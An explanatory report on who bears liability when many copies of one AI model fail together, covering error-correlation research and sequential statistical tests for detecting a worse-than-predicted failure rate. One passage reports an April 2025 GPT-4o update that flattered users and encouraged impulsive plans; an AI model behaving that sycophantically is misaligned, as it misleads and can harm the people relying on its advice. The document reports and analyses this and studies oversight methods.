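# Liability for correlated failures across many copies of one deployed AI model

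## What does it mean for copies of one AI model to fail together?

Liability for correlated failures is the question of who is legally responsible for the harm when many copies of one AI model fail for the same reason. The question arises from how companies deploy these models. A developer, the company that trains a model and issues its updates, produces one large file of numbers, called the weights, that determines how the model responds to any input. It then loads that file onto as many machines as its customers need, and each running instance is a copy. Deployers, the organisations that use the model in their own products or work, rarely train anything and mostly send requests to copies that the developer or a cloud company runs for them.

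Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* describes how the company runs Claude, its family of language models. Millions of people use Claude through Anthropic's own service or through Amazon's and Google's clouds, and the copies run on three makes of chip. Each copy is too large for one chip, so Anthropic spreads it over tens of them. Routing software sends each request to a pool of servers. Users can't tell which pool handled their request, and Anthropic aims for the choice to make no difference to them.

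### What the copies share

Copies of the same version share the same weights, system instructions (standing text that the model receives with every request), safety filters and updates. "Version" here means the model as it stands between two updates, including its system instructions and safety filters as well as its weights.

The definition is wide because a change to the instructions can do damage by itself. On 16 April 2026, according to Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, the company added a line to its coding tool's instructions that capped the length of the model's messages. Several weeks of internal testing had revealed no problem. In one of a broader set of tests run later, two models scored 3% lower with the line than without it, and Anthropic removed it on 20 April. Customers who used the models directly, without the coding tool, noticed nothing because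 their requests didn't include the line. The EU AI Act draws a related distinction. According to the European Commission's *Frequently Asked Questions* on the Act, a model is only a component and needs further parts, such as a user interface, to become an "AI system".

The copies work in different settings. One clinic's copy is used mostly for elderly patients and another's mostly for children; one can look up medical records and another cannot. In some clinics a nurse reads every recommendation before the patient hears it. The same flaw may therefore injure people in one clinic and harm no one in another. Results also vary by chance, because a language model like Claude calculates a probability for each possible next word and then picks at random among the likely ones. If a certain question produces a wrong answer three times in ten, every copy has that same chance of error, but one may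 answer correctly when another does not.

A flaw in a model's weights is present in every copy from the first day, but it stays hidden until an input triggers it. Finding it in one copy means finding it in all of them, and one update can remove it everywhere. Brake pads, by contrast, wear at a rate that depends on mileage, hills and the driver's habits, so a fleet of a thousand cars needs new pads one car at a time, over years. A mechanic who finds a worn pad learns little about the next car, and replacing the pad repairs only that one car.

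A bad batch of brake pads or a badly designed brake gives many cars the same weakness, and recalls exist largely for that reason. Copies of one AI model, though, share nearly all their flaws, and a repair or a new flaw can reach every user within a day or two.

### Three patterns

Failures are correlated when they occur together more often than independent failures would. They can happen at different times and places, because an input that the model handles badly will cause a failure in any copy that receives it. One copy may fail in Phoenix in March and another in San Francisco in May.

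In a recent case, Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, issued a recall in June over a software issue that could let its cars enter closed construction zones at speed (Dent, 2026, *Waymo recalls over 3,800 robotaxis that might drive onto closed freeways*). Cars had driven past ramp-closure signs in several incidents (CBS News, *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones*). In November, the company issued two more recalls, one over closed freeway lanes and one over manual traffic control (Claims Journal, 2026, *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control*). These covered all 4,488 of its driverless vehicles, and the second concerned a failure to stay stopped for police hand signals (Rivers, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*). Only some of the cars had ever met a closed lane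 or a police officer directing traffic, but the recalls included the others because they could be expected to do the same thing. Closed lanes came up twice in about five months, which suggests that the June repair missed some closures or that a different fault led to the same behaviour.

An update produces a different pattern, in which the failure starts on a known date. In April 2025 OpenAI changed GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, and the new version flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged their impulsive plans. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished on Friday. By Sunday the company could see that something was wrong, and late that night it changed the system instructions to reduce the effect. On Monday it began to restore the earlier version, which took about 24 hours. The episode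 lasted less than a week, but the update reached ChatGPT's users at large. OpenAI's tests before the launch had mostly looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update had liked it, though a few expert testers had said that the model felt slightly off.

Some changes reach only some of the copies, and these are harder to spot. The three bugs in Anthropic's postmortem, from August and September 2025, are examples. From 5 August, routing software sent some requests for one model, Sonnet 4, to servers set up for another purpose. This affected 0.8% of requests at first. A routine load-balancing change on 29 August increased the share, which reached 16% in the worst hour on 31 August. On Google's cloud it stayed below 0.0004%. Some users were affected more than others, because a user whose request had gone to the wrong server was likely to have the next one go there too. Two more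 bugs, with different symptoms, appeared on 25 and 26 August. To the people reading the complaints, the problems looked like random, inconsistent decline, and early reports were hard to tell from the usual complaints about any popular product. For weeks nobody identified any of the three shared causes.

An outage is easier to recognise, because people can notice that a service has stopped responding without using statistics. Anthropic's *Elevated errors across many models* (2025) records that a network routing error on 14 December 2025 stopped requests to several Claude models from completing for 78 minutes. During an outage the model gives no answers rather than wrong ones, and the harm depends mainly on whether deployers have a fallback. The cause may also lie outside any one version, in a network that several models use.

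Different models can fail together too. Stanford HAI's *When AI Systems Systemically Fail* (2023) describes research in which commercial systems from competing companies failed the same people more often than chance would predict. The strength of such correlations has to be measured, but copies of one version will have some correlation because they are the same model.

### Who can be made to answer

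The law has several ways of responding to harm from a product, and they differ in what somebody has to show.

Negligence is a failure to take reasonable care. The injured person must identify something the company did, or failed to do, that a careful company would have handled differently. *Products Liability for Artificial Intelligence* (Sharkey, 2024) traces the modern American form to *MacPherson v. Buick*, an early twentieth-century case that let people sue a carmaker even if they hadn't bought directly from it. For an AI model, a negligence claim would examine what the developer tested before an update, what the tests showed, and how quickly it reacted to complaints. It would also examine facts such as OpenAI's decision to go ahead despite its testers' unease.

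Under strict liability, the company pays even if it took every reasonable precaution. Sharkey explains that courts gave several reasons for applying this rule to mass-produced goods. The maker is in the best position to prevent accidents, it can spread the cost through insurance or prices, and a customer hurt by an exploding bottle has little chance of proving what went wrong in the factory.

Product liability is the body of law on harm from defective products, and in the United States it mixes strict liability with negligence. Courts apply strict liability to manufacturing defects, where one item departs from its blueprint, such as a bottle with a hairline crack. For design defects, where the blueprint itself is at fault, most courts weigh the design's risks against its benefits, which is closer to negligence. A flaw in a model's weights looks like a design defect, since each copy matches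 the blueprint exactly. But it is open to argument what makes a model's design defective, and whether such software counts as a product in American law at all. Sharkey argues that it should, because it can do harm on a large scale.

All of these work after an injury, usually through a claim that somebody has to bring. A regulatory trigger, by contrast, is a condition that, once met, requires or allows someone to report, investigate, restrict or recall, whether or not anyone has sued. The condition may be a number of failures, a failure rate, or a single grave event. No court had to find Waymo liable before its November recalls, which came only days after California barred its cars from freeways (Sinkewicz, 2026, *Waymo issues double safety recall days after California bans robotaxis from freeways*).

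The European Union's new Product Liability Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), entitles people harmed by defective products, including software, to compensation without having to prove fault. It covers products that reach the market or enter service after 8 December 2026, while older products remain under the 1985 directive. The EU AI Act regulates AI according to the risk it poses. Most of its rules have applied since 2 August 2026, but those for high-risk systems start later. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* gives 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III and 2 August 2028 for AI inside products that certain other EU laws already regulate.

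The Digital Omnibus on AI, formally the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), postponed those last two dates from 2 August 2026 and 2 August 2027. The Future of Privacy Forum's chart, *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026), shows the changes. The Directive presumes a defect when a product breaks mandatory safety rules meant to prevent the harm in question. One effect of the postponement is a gap of about a year in which this presumption cannot rest on the Act's high-risk rules, because they will not start to apply until December 2027.

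### Nine errors in a month

A hypothetical triage assistant asks patients about their symptoms and recommends how urgently someone should see them. It handles 250,000 consultations a month across 400 clinics, which all use the same version. Before deployment, the developer predicted 2 serious errors per 100,000 consultations, such as telling a patient who is having a heart attack to wait a week. The consultations are the exposure, meaning the amount of use over which failures are counted. At the predicted failure rate of 2 per 100,000, the assistant would make 5 serious errors a month.

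No clinic could check that figure for itself. The average clinic holds 625 consultations a month, so at the predicted rate it would have one serious error in 80 months, or nearly seven years. If the true rate were double, it would have one in a little over three years, and the staff would have no reason to think anything had changed. Only someone who combines reports from many clinics can see a pattern.

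Suppose someone does, and one month brings nine serious errors. They may be bad luck, since even if the developer's prediction is exactly right and the errors are unrelated, about one month in fifteen will have nine or more. Or a single flaw may have caused most of them. For example, seven of the nine patients might have been taking the same blood thinner, whose name the assistant misreads. Or the model may be worse than predicted, with a true rate of 4 errors per 100,000 and unrelated errors scattered across all ages and complaints.

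If it was luck, restricting the assistant would be a false alarm, and 400 clinics would lose a tool that works as well as its developer promised (though a patient it harmed may still have a claim). If the problem is the name of the drug, the developer should correct that at once, and every clinic should recheck its patients on the drug, including clinics that have reported nothing, because their copies misread the name too. The assistant could continue its other work. If the model is worse overall, no single correction would fix it. The regulator would have to decide whether twice the predicted rate is still acceptable, and the developer would have to explain why it told the clinics otherwise. When the reports come in, the regulator has only a count of nine, which is consistent with all three explanations.

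## How strongly do the failures of AI models correlate?

The triage assistant may make nine serious errors in a month by chance, but such months are more common if errors tend to occur together, so the strength of that tendency matters. To measure it, researchers usually give the same test question to two copies of a model, or to two different models, and count how often both get it wrong.

### The correlation coefficient

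For each input, write 1 if a model fails and 0 if it doesn't. Do this for two models over many inputs, and the correlation coefficient, written ρ, measures how far their 1s fall on the same inputs. It is 0 if the failures are independent and 1 if both models fail on exactly the same inputs. If the models fail at rates p₁ and p₂, the chance that both fail on one input follows from ρ, as Gorbett, Shaham and Jana show in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026):

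P(both fail) = p₁p₂ + ρ × √(p₁(1 − p₁)) × √(p₂(1 − p₂))

The product p₁p₂ is the overlap expected by chance, and the rest is due to correlation. Suppose two assistants each fail on 10% of cases. If their failures are independent, they fail together on 1% of cases. If ρ is 0.5, the extra overlap is 0.5 × 0.1 × 0.9, or 4.5%, so they fail together on 5.5% of cases. When one fails, the chance that the other fails too is then 55%.

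When failures are rare, correlation accounts for nearly all the cases in which two models fail together. If two assistants each make 2 serious errors per 100,000 consultations and their errors are independent, both would fail the same patient once in 2.5 billion consultations. With a correlation (ρ) of 0.5, this would happen once in 100,000.

### Copies of one model

Copies of one model mostly fail on the same questions. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, sampled repeated answers from the best model in a group and found a correlation of 0.80 between the errors in different samples. At that correlation, if a model misses 15% of questions and one copy misses a particular question, another copy will miss it 83% of the time. The second copy answers correctly in about one case in six because the model's choice of words is partly random.

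An experiment with images gives a similar range. In *VLMs Trace Without Tracking* (2026), six models were asked to follow paths through pictures and report a sequence of eight colours, with three runs per model. The agreement between a model's runs on which pictures it got wrong, corrected for chance, ranged from 0.64 to 0.96 across the models. This measure equals ρ when the two runs have the same error rate. When two runs both failed on a picture, they gave the same wrong sequence in 42% to 74% of cases, depending on the model. There are so many possible sequences that two wrong answers would almost never match by chance.

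Many recent models write out intermediate steps before they answer, which is known as reasoning. This makes them more accurate, but it also seems to make their remaining errors more alike. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, tested two sizes of Qwen3, an open model whose reasoning can be switched on or off without changing the weights. The models answered 1,171 problems eight times each in both modes. On the multiple-choice sets, two wrong answers to the same problem matched 74% to 77% of the time with reasoning on, and 59% to 65% with it off. The difference went in the same direction in all ten comparisons. It remained when Althoubi looked only at problems that both modes had got wrong at least twice, so it isn't just that reasoning leaves the hardest problems unsolved. With reasoning on, the share of problems on which fewer than half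 of the answers were right fell from 37% to 14%. If larger commercial models behave the same way, a clinic that switches to a reasoning model should expect fewer failures, but the remaining ones will be more like those in other clinics.

The evidence is mixed on whether copies of a model make the same errors when deployers word a question differently. In *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026), students on a graduate course put hard science questions to the same models with varying prompts. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 was confidently wrong, meaning that its repeated answers settled on a wrong option, for at least one student in 50% of cases and for every student in 28%, so more than half of these errors occurred whoever asked. But shuffling the answer options changed many answers. GPT-4.1 kept the same most frequent answer across all orders on 56% of the questions, and a smaller version of it did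 so on only 35%. Althoubi notes that the students did not log which snapshot of a model they used, so an unnoticed change of version may account for some of the variation.

Medical cases suggest that rewording prompts alone does little to prevent repeated mistakes. *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs* (2026) took serious mistakes that clinicians had validated and described the same clinical situations in superficially different ways. Among models with similar benchmark scores, those that behaved more consistently across related prompts also repeated more of the mistakes. This pattern holds between models and can't be used to predict which topics a given model will get wrong. It is still a problem for buyers, who usually want a consistent model.

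Local tools might reduce the correlation between failures more than differences in wording do. A copy that can look up a drug in the clinic's records may correct a misreading that a copy without access would repeat. But if every clinic buys the same drug database, one wrong entry can mislead every copy, including those that would have been right on their own. The repeated-run experiments don't settle how tools affect the correlation because they used self-contained questions.

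### Different models

Rishi Bommasani and colleagues studied the idea that models built from the same components tend to produce the same outcomes. The Stanford research on competing commercial systems that fail the same people grew out of this idea.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) looked for the same thing in language models, on a much larger scale. It compared the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% for random choices. On another leaderboard, with 349 models and usually ten options per question, wrong answers matched 42% of the time, compared with 13% for random choices. These figures differ from ρ because they measure only whether two models' wrong answers match, not how often the models are wrong together.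 They are still relevant to harm, because two assistants that make the same mistake will also injure people in the same way.

Wrong answers matched more often when two models came from the same company, by 2 to 7 percentage points on the two leaderboards. A shared architecture also raised the rate of matching wrong answers. More accurate models made more similar mistakes, even if they came from different companies and had different architectures.

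Kim and colleagues then simulated a job market with real résumés. Up to 20 firms ranked the same applicants for the same job, and each interviewed its top quarter. If 20 firms ranked at random, only 0.3% of applicants would get no interviews. When each firm used a language model picked at random, about 20% got none. This suggests that a rejected applicant may gain little from being assessed by another model, though the 20% isn't a count of errors, since some of those people were presumably a poor match for the job.

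A backup model can't help with inputs that every model gets wrong. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) found that all 37 models tested got the same 160 of about 12,000 questions wrong. Chen (2026) tested 67 models from 21 providers, and all of them missed the same 17 of 330 maths problems, or 5.2%. With so few cases, the true rate could be anywhere from 3% to 8%.

Correlations between pairs of models don't reveal how often all the models fail together. Suppose three models each miss 10 questions out of 100, and any two of them have 5 misses in common. All three might miss the same 5 questions, with each missing 5 others alone. Or each pair might share a different 5, so that all three never miss the same question. Every pairwise correlation is 0.44 in both cases, but in the first, choosing a different model wouldn't help on 5% of the questions, while in the second, at least one model is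 right on every question. Chen estimated from the pairwise correlations that all 67 models would fail together on about 2% of the maths problems, but the actual rate was more than twice that.

The format of the question also made a large difference. Chen gave a group of models 79 graduate-level science questions. When the questions came with answer options, at least one model got each question right, but without the options, all the models got the same 10 questions wrong. Patients describing chest pain to a triage assistant don't supply answer options, so the open format is probably the better guide to its failures.

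Much of the correlation may arise because some questions are hard. Zinner (2026), in *When Do Diverse Models Fail Together?*, analysed 27,842 test items and found a median agreement between models of 0.498 after correcting for chance. Adjusting for each item's difficulty as well left a median correlation of −0.018, which is practically zero. However, a newer panel of ten models still showed a small positive dependence between families, and severely contradictory instructions made joint failures more than four times as common.

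Zinner's adjustment explains the shared failures but doesn't make them any rarer. If two assistants both send a heart-attack patient home because the symptoms were unusual, the difficulty of the case doesn't reduce the harm to the patient. It does affect the remedy, because changing supplier is unlikely to help with a case that is hard for every model but may well help if one model misreads the name of a drug.

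### Do more providers help?

The most pessimistic answer comes from *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (Ross, So and colleagues, 2026), a study of simulated financial markets. Ross, So and colleagues gave seven language models 64 trading scenarios. They estimated how strongly each model traded on the gap between an asset's price and its true value, removed that effect, and measured how far the remaining behaviour correlated between models in all 21 pairs. The correlation was higher between models that were more capable on general benchmarks. Sharing a provider made no statistically significant difference.

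Ross and colleagues think capability is the main source of correlation, and conclude that deploying models from more providers doesn't address it. They suggest that capable models trained on overlapping data may learn to detect the same things, or that training on human preferences may push them towards the same responses. They leave the mechanism to later work.

Their reasoning uses a standard formula. If N models each have variance σ² in this remaining behaviour and their average correlation is ρ, the variance of their average is (1 − ρ)σ²/N + ρσ². Adding models shrinks the first term towards zero but does not change the second. In their data the second term was 0.010, about half of the 0.021 variance for a single model, so even an unlimited number of models would remove only about half of the variance. Going from one model to two achieves half of that reduction.

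The finding about providers is too weak to support the conclusion. The paper lists eight models, two from each of four companies, and seven took part in this test, so only three of the 21 pairs can have shared a provider. An effect would have to be very large to show up in three pairs. Kim and colleagues, with hundreds of models, did find a provider effect. So did Chen, whose models had an average correlation of 0.53 within a family and 0.46 between families on a mixed set of questions, though the gap was only 0.02 on a harder set. Ross and colleagues also point out that two capable models from different companies correlate more than two weak models from the same company. But a deployer with a capable model would normally want a capable backup, so the relevant comparison is between capable models from the same company and capable models from different companies.

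The simulated markets, too, each contained only one family of models, with random traders making up the rest. When the models had sound information, a larger share of them brought prices closer to the true value. The researchers then gave every model commentary claiming that the asset was worth 25% to 30% less than it seemed. With only language models trading, prices ended up five to seven times as far from the true value as they did with random traders alone. According to an appendix to the paper, mixing families would remove the part of the correlation that comes from a family's shared training. The part that comes from shared surroundings would remain, since the commentary, for example, would have reached every family.

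Large buyers and providers nonetheless ordinarily run several model families and keep backups, and Chen's figures partly support this practice. Errors correlated at 0.42 between different models of similar quality, roughly half the 0.80 for repeated answers from one model. So for someone who relies on a single model, a different model is a much better backup than another copy.

How much the backup helps depends on how the deployer uses it. Majority votes have a poor record. In Chen's test, a vote among three similarly good models beat three answers from the best one by 2.7 percentage points on average, but when the three differed in quality, the vote usually did worse than the best model alone. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that a vote among 15 models got 84.3% of questions right, while the best model alone got 90.5%. At least one of the 15 was right on 98.4%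 of questions, but the vote often missed the right answer because the models that failed on a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time.

A backup can also help catch errors if a person checks every case on which the two models disagree. Suppose Chen's correlations held for the triage assistant's 5 serious errors a month. A second copy of the same model would disagree on about 1 of the 5, and a different but equally good model would disagree on about 3. The other 2 would go unnoticed because both models would have made a serious error on the same patient. The person would also have to side with the right model, and these figures don't include false alarms.

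Gorbett and colleagues are more sceptical about mixing families. They had 15 open models judge whether claims were true, and used simple classifiers to read the verdicts from the models' internal activity. Pairing models from different families lowered the correlation of their errors from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another type of classifier, that share rose slightly. Much of this follows from the formula for joint failure. The classifiers were wrong on roughly a fifth of the claims, and at that rate two models often err together by coincidence, which lowering the correlation doesn't prevent. At 2 errors per 100,000, almost no joint failures would be coincidental, and the same drop in correlation would cut joint failures by more than a quarter.

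*Zurich warns separate AI systems can fail together* (Cueto, 2026) describes a November 2026 report by Zurich Insurance Group and the University of St. Gallen that separates concentration from correlation. Concentration means that many organisations depend on one provider, model or piece of infrastructure, so one disruption hits all of them. The report uses correlation to mean that separate systems fail in similar ways because they share data, design or decision logic, even though nothing has broken down. A backup from another company protects well against an outage like Anthropic's 78-minute one in December 2025, but less well against a mistake that both models make.

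Even against outages, a backup helps only if it is separate from the product it backs up. Three model providers account for over 80% of deployments, according to *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026). This concentration worries insurers because unrelated customers could file claims at the same time. It also means that two triage products from different vendors may send their questions to the same model, in which case a clinic that buys one as a backup for the other is only getting another copy of that model.

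### From test questions to injuries

These figures come from test questions and simulations, and none of the studies recorded who was hurt when a deployed model failed. The Zurich and St. Gallen report is based on 50 interviews, 36 of them with Zurich's own executives. According to Business Quarter's *Shared AI weaknesses threaten business resilience* (2026), the report was not meant to measure how often AI systems fail together or what the losses are.

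The correlation between real harms could be lower or higher than the correlation between failures on the tests. Researchers tend to choose questions that models often get wrong, because a test that every model passes provides little information. Serious errors in use may be much rarer, such as 2 per 100,000 consultations, and may have quite different causes. People may also catch errors before they cause injury. Nurses at different clinics will probably all catch an absurd recommendation, but they may all miss one that is wrong but plausible.

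Another difficulty is that the tests compare answers to the same input, whereas two clinics rarely see the same patient. Suppose the assistant always misreads the name of one blood thinner. If patients who take it arrive at a steady rate, the errors won't cluster more than they would by chance. They will cluster if many such patients arrive at once, for instance because doctors have just begun to prescribe the drug widely. The correlation between errors in different clinics thus depends on the patients as well as the model, and it could be far below 0.80 even if every copy has the same flaw.

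After a single failure, the developer can partly determine how strongly the model's failures correlate. It can rerun the failed consultation a hundred times, then vary the patient's age, the wording and the available records, and count how often the error recurs. If the error recurs whenever the drug's name appears and rarely otherwise, the developer has found the shared cause.

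## How many failures show that a model is worse than predicted?

Rerunning a failed consultation can reveal a shared cause, but it can't show whether the triage assistant makes more serious errors overall than its developer predicted. That requires comparing the number of errors with the number expected and deciding how large an excess is too large to attribute to chance. The calculation is simplest if the errors are independent. Errors with a shared cause arrive in clusters and need different methods, which build on the simple case.

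### A limit for one month

Suppose the regulator investigates after any month with 10 or more serious errors. When errors are rare and independent, their number follows the Poisson distribution, which depends only on the expected number. With 5 expected, the chance of exactly x errors is e⁻⁵ × 5ˣ / x!. Adding up the chances of 10, 11, 12 and so on gives 3.2%. An assistant exactly as good as predicted would cause a false alarm in about one month in 31.

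The p-value is the chance of a result at least as extreme as the one observed if the prediction is right. Many researchers call a result statistically significant when its p-value is below 5%. By that convention, ten errors are significant but nine, with a p-value of 6.8%, are not, even though the evidence is nearly the same.

The limit must also detect a model that is worse than predicted, and the probability that it does is called its power. If the true error rate doubles to 4 per 100,000, the assistant makes an average of 10 errors a month and reaches the limit in only 54% of months. If the rate rises by half, to 3 per 100,000, it reaches the limit in 22% of months. A month below the limit is therefore weak evidence that the model is as reliable as predicted.

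| Errors needed for an alarm | False alarm in one month | False alarm within a year | Chance of catching a doubled rate in one month |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 6.8% | 57% | 67% |
| 10 | 3.2% | 32% | 54% |
| 11 | 1.4% | 15% | 42% |
| 12 | 0.5% | 6% | 30% |
| 13 | 0.2% | 2% | 21% |

Changing the limit reduces one kind of mistake but increases the other, while more exposure reduces both. Over three months, the developer's prediction implies 15 errors. A limit of 23 for that period has about the same false-alarm rate as a limit of 10 for one month, but it catches a doubled error rate 92% of the time. However, a model with the doubled rate makes about 15 extra serious errors during those three months. Pooling reports from more clinics would provide the same exposure sooner.

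The chance that an alarm is right depends on how common bad products are, as well as on the false-alarm rate of 3.2%. Suppose a regulator watches 1,000 products of this size and 50 of them fail at twice the predicted rate. In one month, about 27 of those 50 reach the limit of 10, and so do about 30 of the 950 good ones. An alarm then has about a 47% chance of being right, not 96.8%.

### Looking again every month

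With a limit of 10, a good model has a 32% chance of at least one false alarm in a year of monthly checks. Industrial statisticians met this problem on armaments production lines in the Second World War. *Shipman's statistical legacy* (Spiegelhalter and Best, 2004) explains that doctors with normal results will also look odd eventually if they are tested often enough.

Raising the limit to 13 errors a month cuts the yearly chance of a false alarm to about 2%, but a doubled error rate then goes unnoticed in four months out of five. A monthly limit also ignores earlier months. Three consecutive months with nine errors each would not trigger it, although 27 or more errors in three months, when 15 are expected, occur by chance only about once in 300 such periods.

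Abraham Wald's sequential probability ratio test keeps a running score of how much more probable the observed errors are under one hypothesis than under another. Here, the first hypothesis is that the error rate has doubled, and the second is that it is as predicted. If the prediction is five errors a month, a month with x errors is 2ˣ × e⁻⁵ times as probable under the first hypothesis as under the second. For nine errors, that ratio is about 3.5.

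One can combine months by multiplying these ratios or, more easily, by adding their logarithms. Each error then adds ln 2, or 0.69, to the score, and each month subtracts 5. *Signal Detection and Monitoring Based on Longitudinal Healthcare Data* describes this form of the test for detecting drug side effects. When testing for a rate r times as high as predicted, each event adds ln r and each period subtracts r − 1 times the expected number of events.

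The alarm level depends on how often the regulator will tolerate a false alarm or a missed problem. Wald's approximation divides the desired power (here 80%) by the acceptable chance of a false alarm (5%). The result is 16, so the alarm sounds when the score reaches ln 16, or 2.77. With nine errors a month, the score is 1.24 after one month, 2.48 after two and 3.71 after three. The alarm sounds in the third month, although no single month reached a limit of 10.

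*Evaluation of an automated safety surveillance system* applied a version of the test to 23,020 heart bypass admissions in Massachusetts to find hospitals where patients had at least twice the expected odds of dying within 30 days. The test raised six alerts at three hospitals in 83 hospital-years, while the state's public reports had identified five cases at two hospitals.

Wald's test also has a lower limit, which is −1.56 with the same tolerances. Once the score falls that far, the test ends and accepts the model. A single month with four errors would be enough to reach the limit. This suits a factory deciding whether to accept a batch of shells, but an AI model stays in use and may get worse later.

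Removing the lower limit creates another problem, because a good record would then delay the alarm. At the predicted rate the score falls by about 1.5 a month, so after ten normal months it stands near −15. If the rate then doubled, the score would rise by about 1.9 a month and take more than nine months to reach the alarm level.

The cumulative sum chart, or CUSUM, solves this by resetting the score to zero whenever the month's result would take it below zero. According to *Debate*, an article on monitoring surgeons, this floor is meant to help the chart catch a decline quickly, even after a run of good results.

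A chart that runs indefinitely will eventually produce a false alarm, so its designers look at the average time between false alarms. With monthly checks and the alarm at ln 16, the triage chart would average nearly eight years between false alarms and take about 2.3 months to detect a doubled rate. A plain monthly limit of 11 would give a false alarm about every six years and take 2.4 months to detect the same change. The chart is only slightly better for a doubling. It helps more with smaller increases, because these may never produce a month with an unusually high count.

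### How vaccine monitors watch for harm

Wald's test and the CUSUM need a guess about how much worse the model might be. Vaccine researchers often use a version that estimates this from the data, the maximised sequential probability ratio test. After each event it finds the increase in the rate that fits the observed count best, and scores that increase against no increase. If c events have occurred and μ were expected, and c is larger, the score is

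(μ − c) + c × ln(c/μ)

This flexibility makes it easier for luck to produce a high score, so the alarm level has to be higher. *Continuous Post-Market Sequential Safety Surveillance with Minimum Events to Signal* (Kulldorff and Silva, 2015) gives the exact levels. If monitoring ends when the expected number of errors reaches 50, which would take ten months for the triage assistant, the level is 3.82. This keeps the chance of a false alarm at 5% over the whole ten months, even if somebody checks after every error. Nine errors in the first month score only 1.29, but 13 in that month would set off the alarm, as would three on the first day.

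Applied to the triage assistant, those figures give an average wait of 1.8 months to detect a doubled failure rate. A monthly limit of 10 takes about as long, but has a 28% risk of a false alarm over ten months. If the rate is ten times as high as predicted, the test detects it in less than two days on average. If the rate is 1.5 times as high, the test misses about one case in five and takes an average of four months when it succeeds. A regulator who relies on the test could therefore expect to catch a disastrous update within days, but could still overlook a moderate decline for most of a year.

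Kulldorff and Silva also found that the test works better if it can't sound an alarm after only one or two events. When they required at least six, its power to detect a 50% increase rose from 80% to 85%, and it detected a doubling slightly sooner. However, it took longer to detect very large increases. They consider a minimum of three to six events reasonable.

The Vaccine Safety Datalink, which uses the health records of several large American health plans, pioneered this sort of monitoring. Researchers checked 23 serious outcomes every week among 10.2 million eligible members from December 2020 to June 2021, according to *Surveillance for Adverse Events After COVID-19 mRNA Vaccination* (2021). In a separate American study of children, *Safety of Ancestral Monovalent BNT162b2, mRNA-1273, and NVX-CoV2373 COVID-19 Vaccines*, two of the 15 outcomes tested reached the alarm level: inflammation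 of the heart or its lining in 12- to 17-year-olds, and seizures in young children.

These systems depend on knowing how many events to expect, and that number can change over time. *Vaccine Safety Surveillance Systems* describes a trial run with whooping cough vaccines. The researchers expected the older, whole-cell vaccine to cause more seizures than its replacement, but their data showed the opposite. Recorded seizure rates had changed a lot over the years, most likely because data collection had improved. An AI regulator could make the same mistake if clinics get better at noticing and reporting errors, because the count will rise even if the assistant hasn't changed.

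Late reports also cause problems for sequential tests, which, as *Robust Alpha Spending for Unstable Data* points out, assume that past data stay fixed. A missed heart attack is usually discovered within days, but a missed cancer may take a year, so March's count may still be growing the following winter. The regulator must either wait until the counts stop changing or use a test that allows for revisions.

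### Tests that can run indefinitely

Unlike the maximised test, a newer family of tests, called anytime-valid, needs no end date. *Three Years of r/ChatGPT* (2026), a study that monitors posts about ChatGPT, defines an anytime-valid test as one whose chance of ever raising a false alarm stays below a chosen level, even with unlimited data.

In the triage example, a running product starts at 1 and is multiplied each month by 2ˣ × e⁻⁵, Wald's ratio for that month. If the prediction is right, this factor is usually small and sometimes large, but it averages exactly 1. Ville's inequality, which *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (2026) gives as the formal guarantee behind these methods, then implies that the product has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20. An alarm set at 20 therefore has at most a 5% risk of ever being false, however long the model stays in use.

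Statisticians call such a number an e-value. A p-value is valid only if the sample size was fixed in advance, as *Recipes for Calibration Checks in Safety-Critical Applications* (2026) explains, whereas an e-value stays valid even if people check it at any time and then decide whether to continue. A long good record pushes the simple product towards zero, a weakness it shares with Wald's score without a lower limit. Some designs therefore restart the product at intervals, and must then account for the extra chances of a false alarm.

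The guarantee holds only if its assumptions are true. *When the Martingale Never Stops Firing* (2026) reports that a related type of detector, run on real streams of forecasts, raised an alarm in all 135 runs at every threshold tested. Changing the detector doesn't help when the data violate its assumptions. The paper recommends running the installed system on clean data and publishing how often it raises an alarm. For the triage assistant, that could mean replaying a period that reviewers have already checked by hand.

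### Bristol and Shipman

Two medical cases offer a rare test of whether these methods would have helped. In the 1980s and 1990s, more babies than expected died after heart surgery at the Bristol Royal Infirmary. Over roughly the same period, Harold Shipman, a family doctor near Manchester, murdered more than 200 of his patients. Both cases led to public inquiries, which asked whether anyone could have noticed sooner.

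In *Risk-adjusted sequential probability ratio tests* (2003), Spiegelhalter, Grigg and colleagues applied Wald's test retrospectively to records of operations on children under one at Bristol from 1984 to 1995, and of deaths among Shipman's patients aged 65 and over from 1979 to 1997. For comparison, they also tested the records of a team of heart surgeons in London and found no significant excess of deaths. "Risk-adjusted" means that the expected number of deaths depends on how ill or old the patients were.

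At Bristol, the test could have raised an alarm once the 1991 national register of heart surgery was published. For Shipman, who was arrested in 1998, it could have done so in 1985 or 1997, depending on the source of the data and on whom the researchers compared him with. He killed his 65th victim in January 1986. The 12-year difference, for the same man and the same type of test, shows how much the date of the alarm depends on the expected number of deaths.

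Spiegelhalter and Best note that even the 1985 alarm was possible only in theory, because nobody had the necessary data on individual doctors' death rates. Researchers at Imperial College London later ran CUSUM charts for the Shipman Inquiry on 1,009 family doctors with records from 1993 to 1999. Twelve doctors, including Shipman, crossed the alarm level. The other 11 had many patients in care homes, which probably explained their high death rates.

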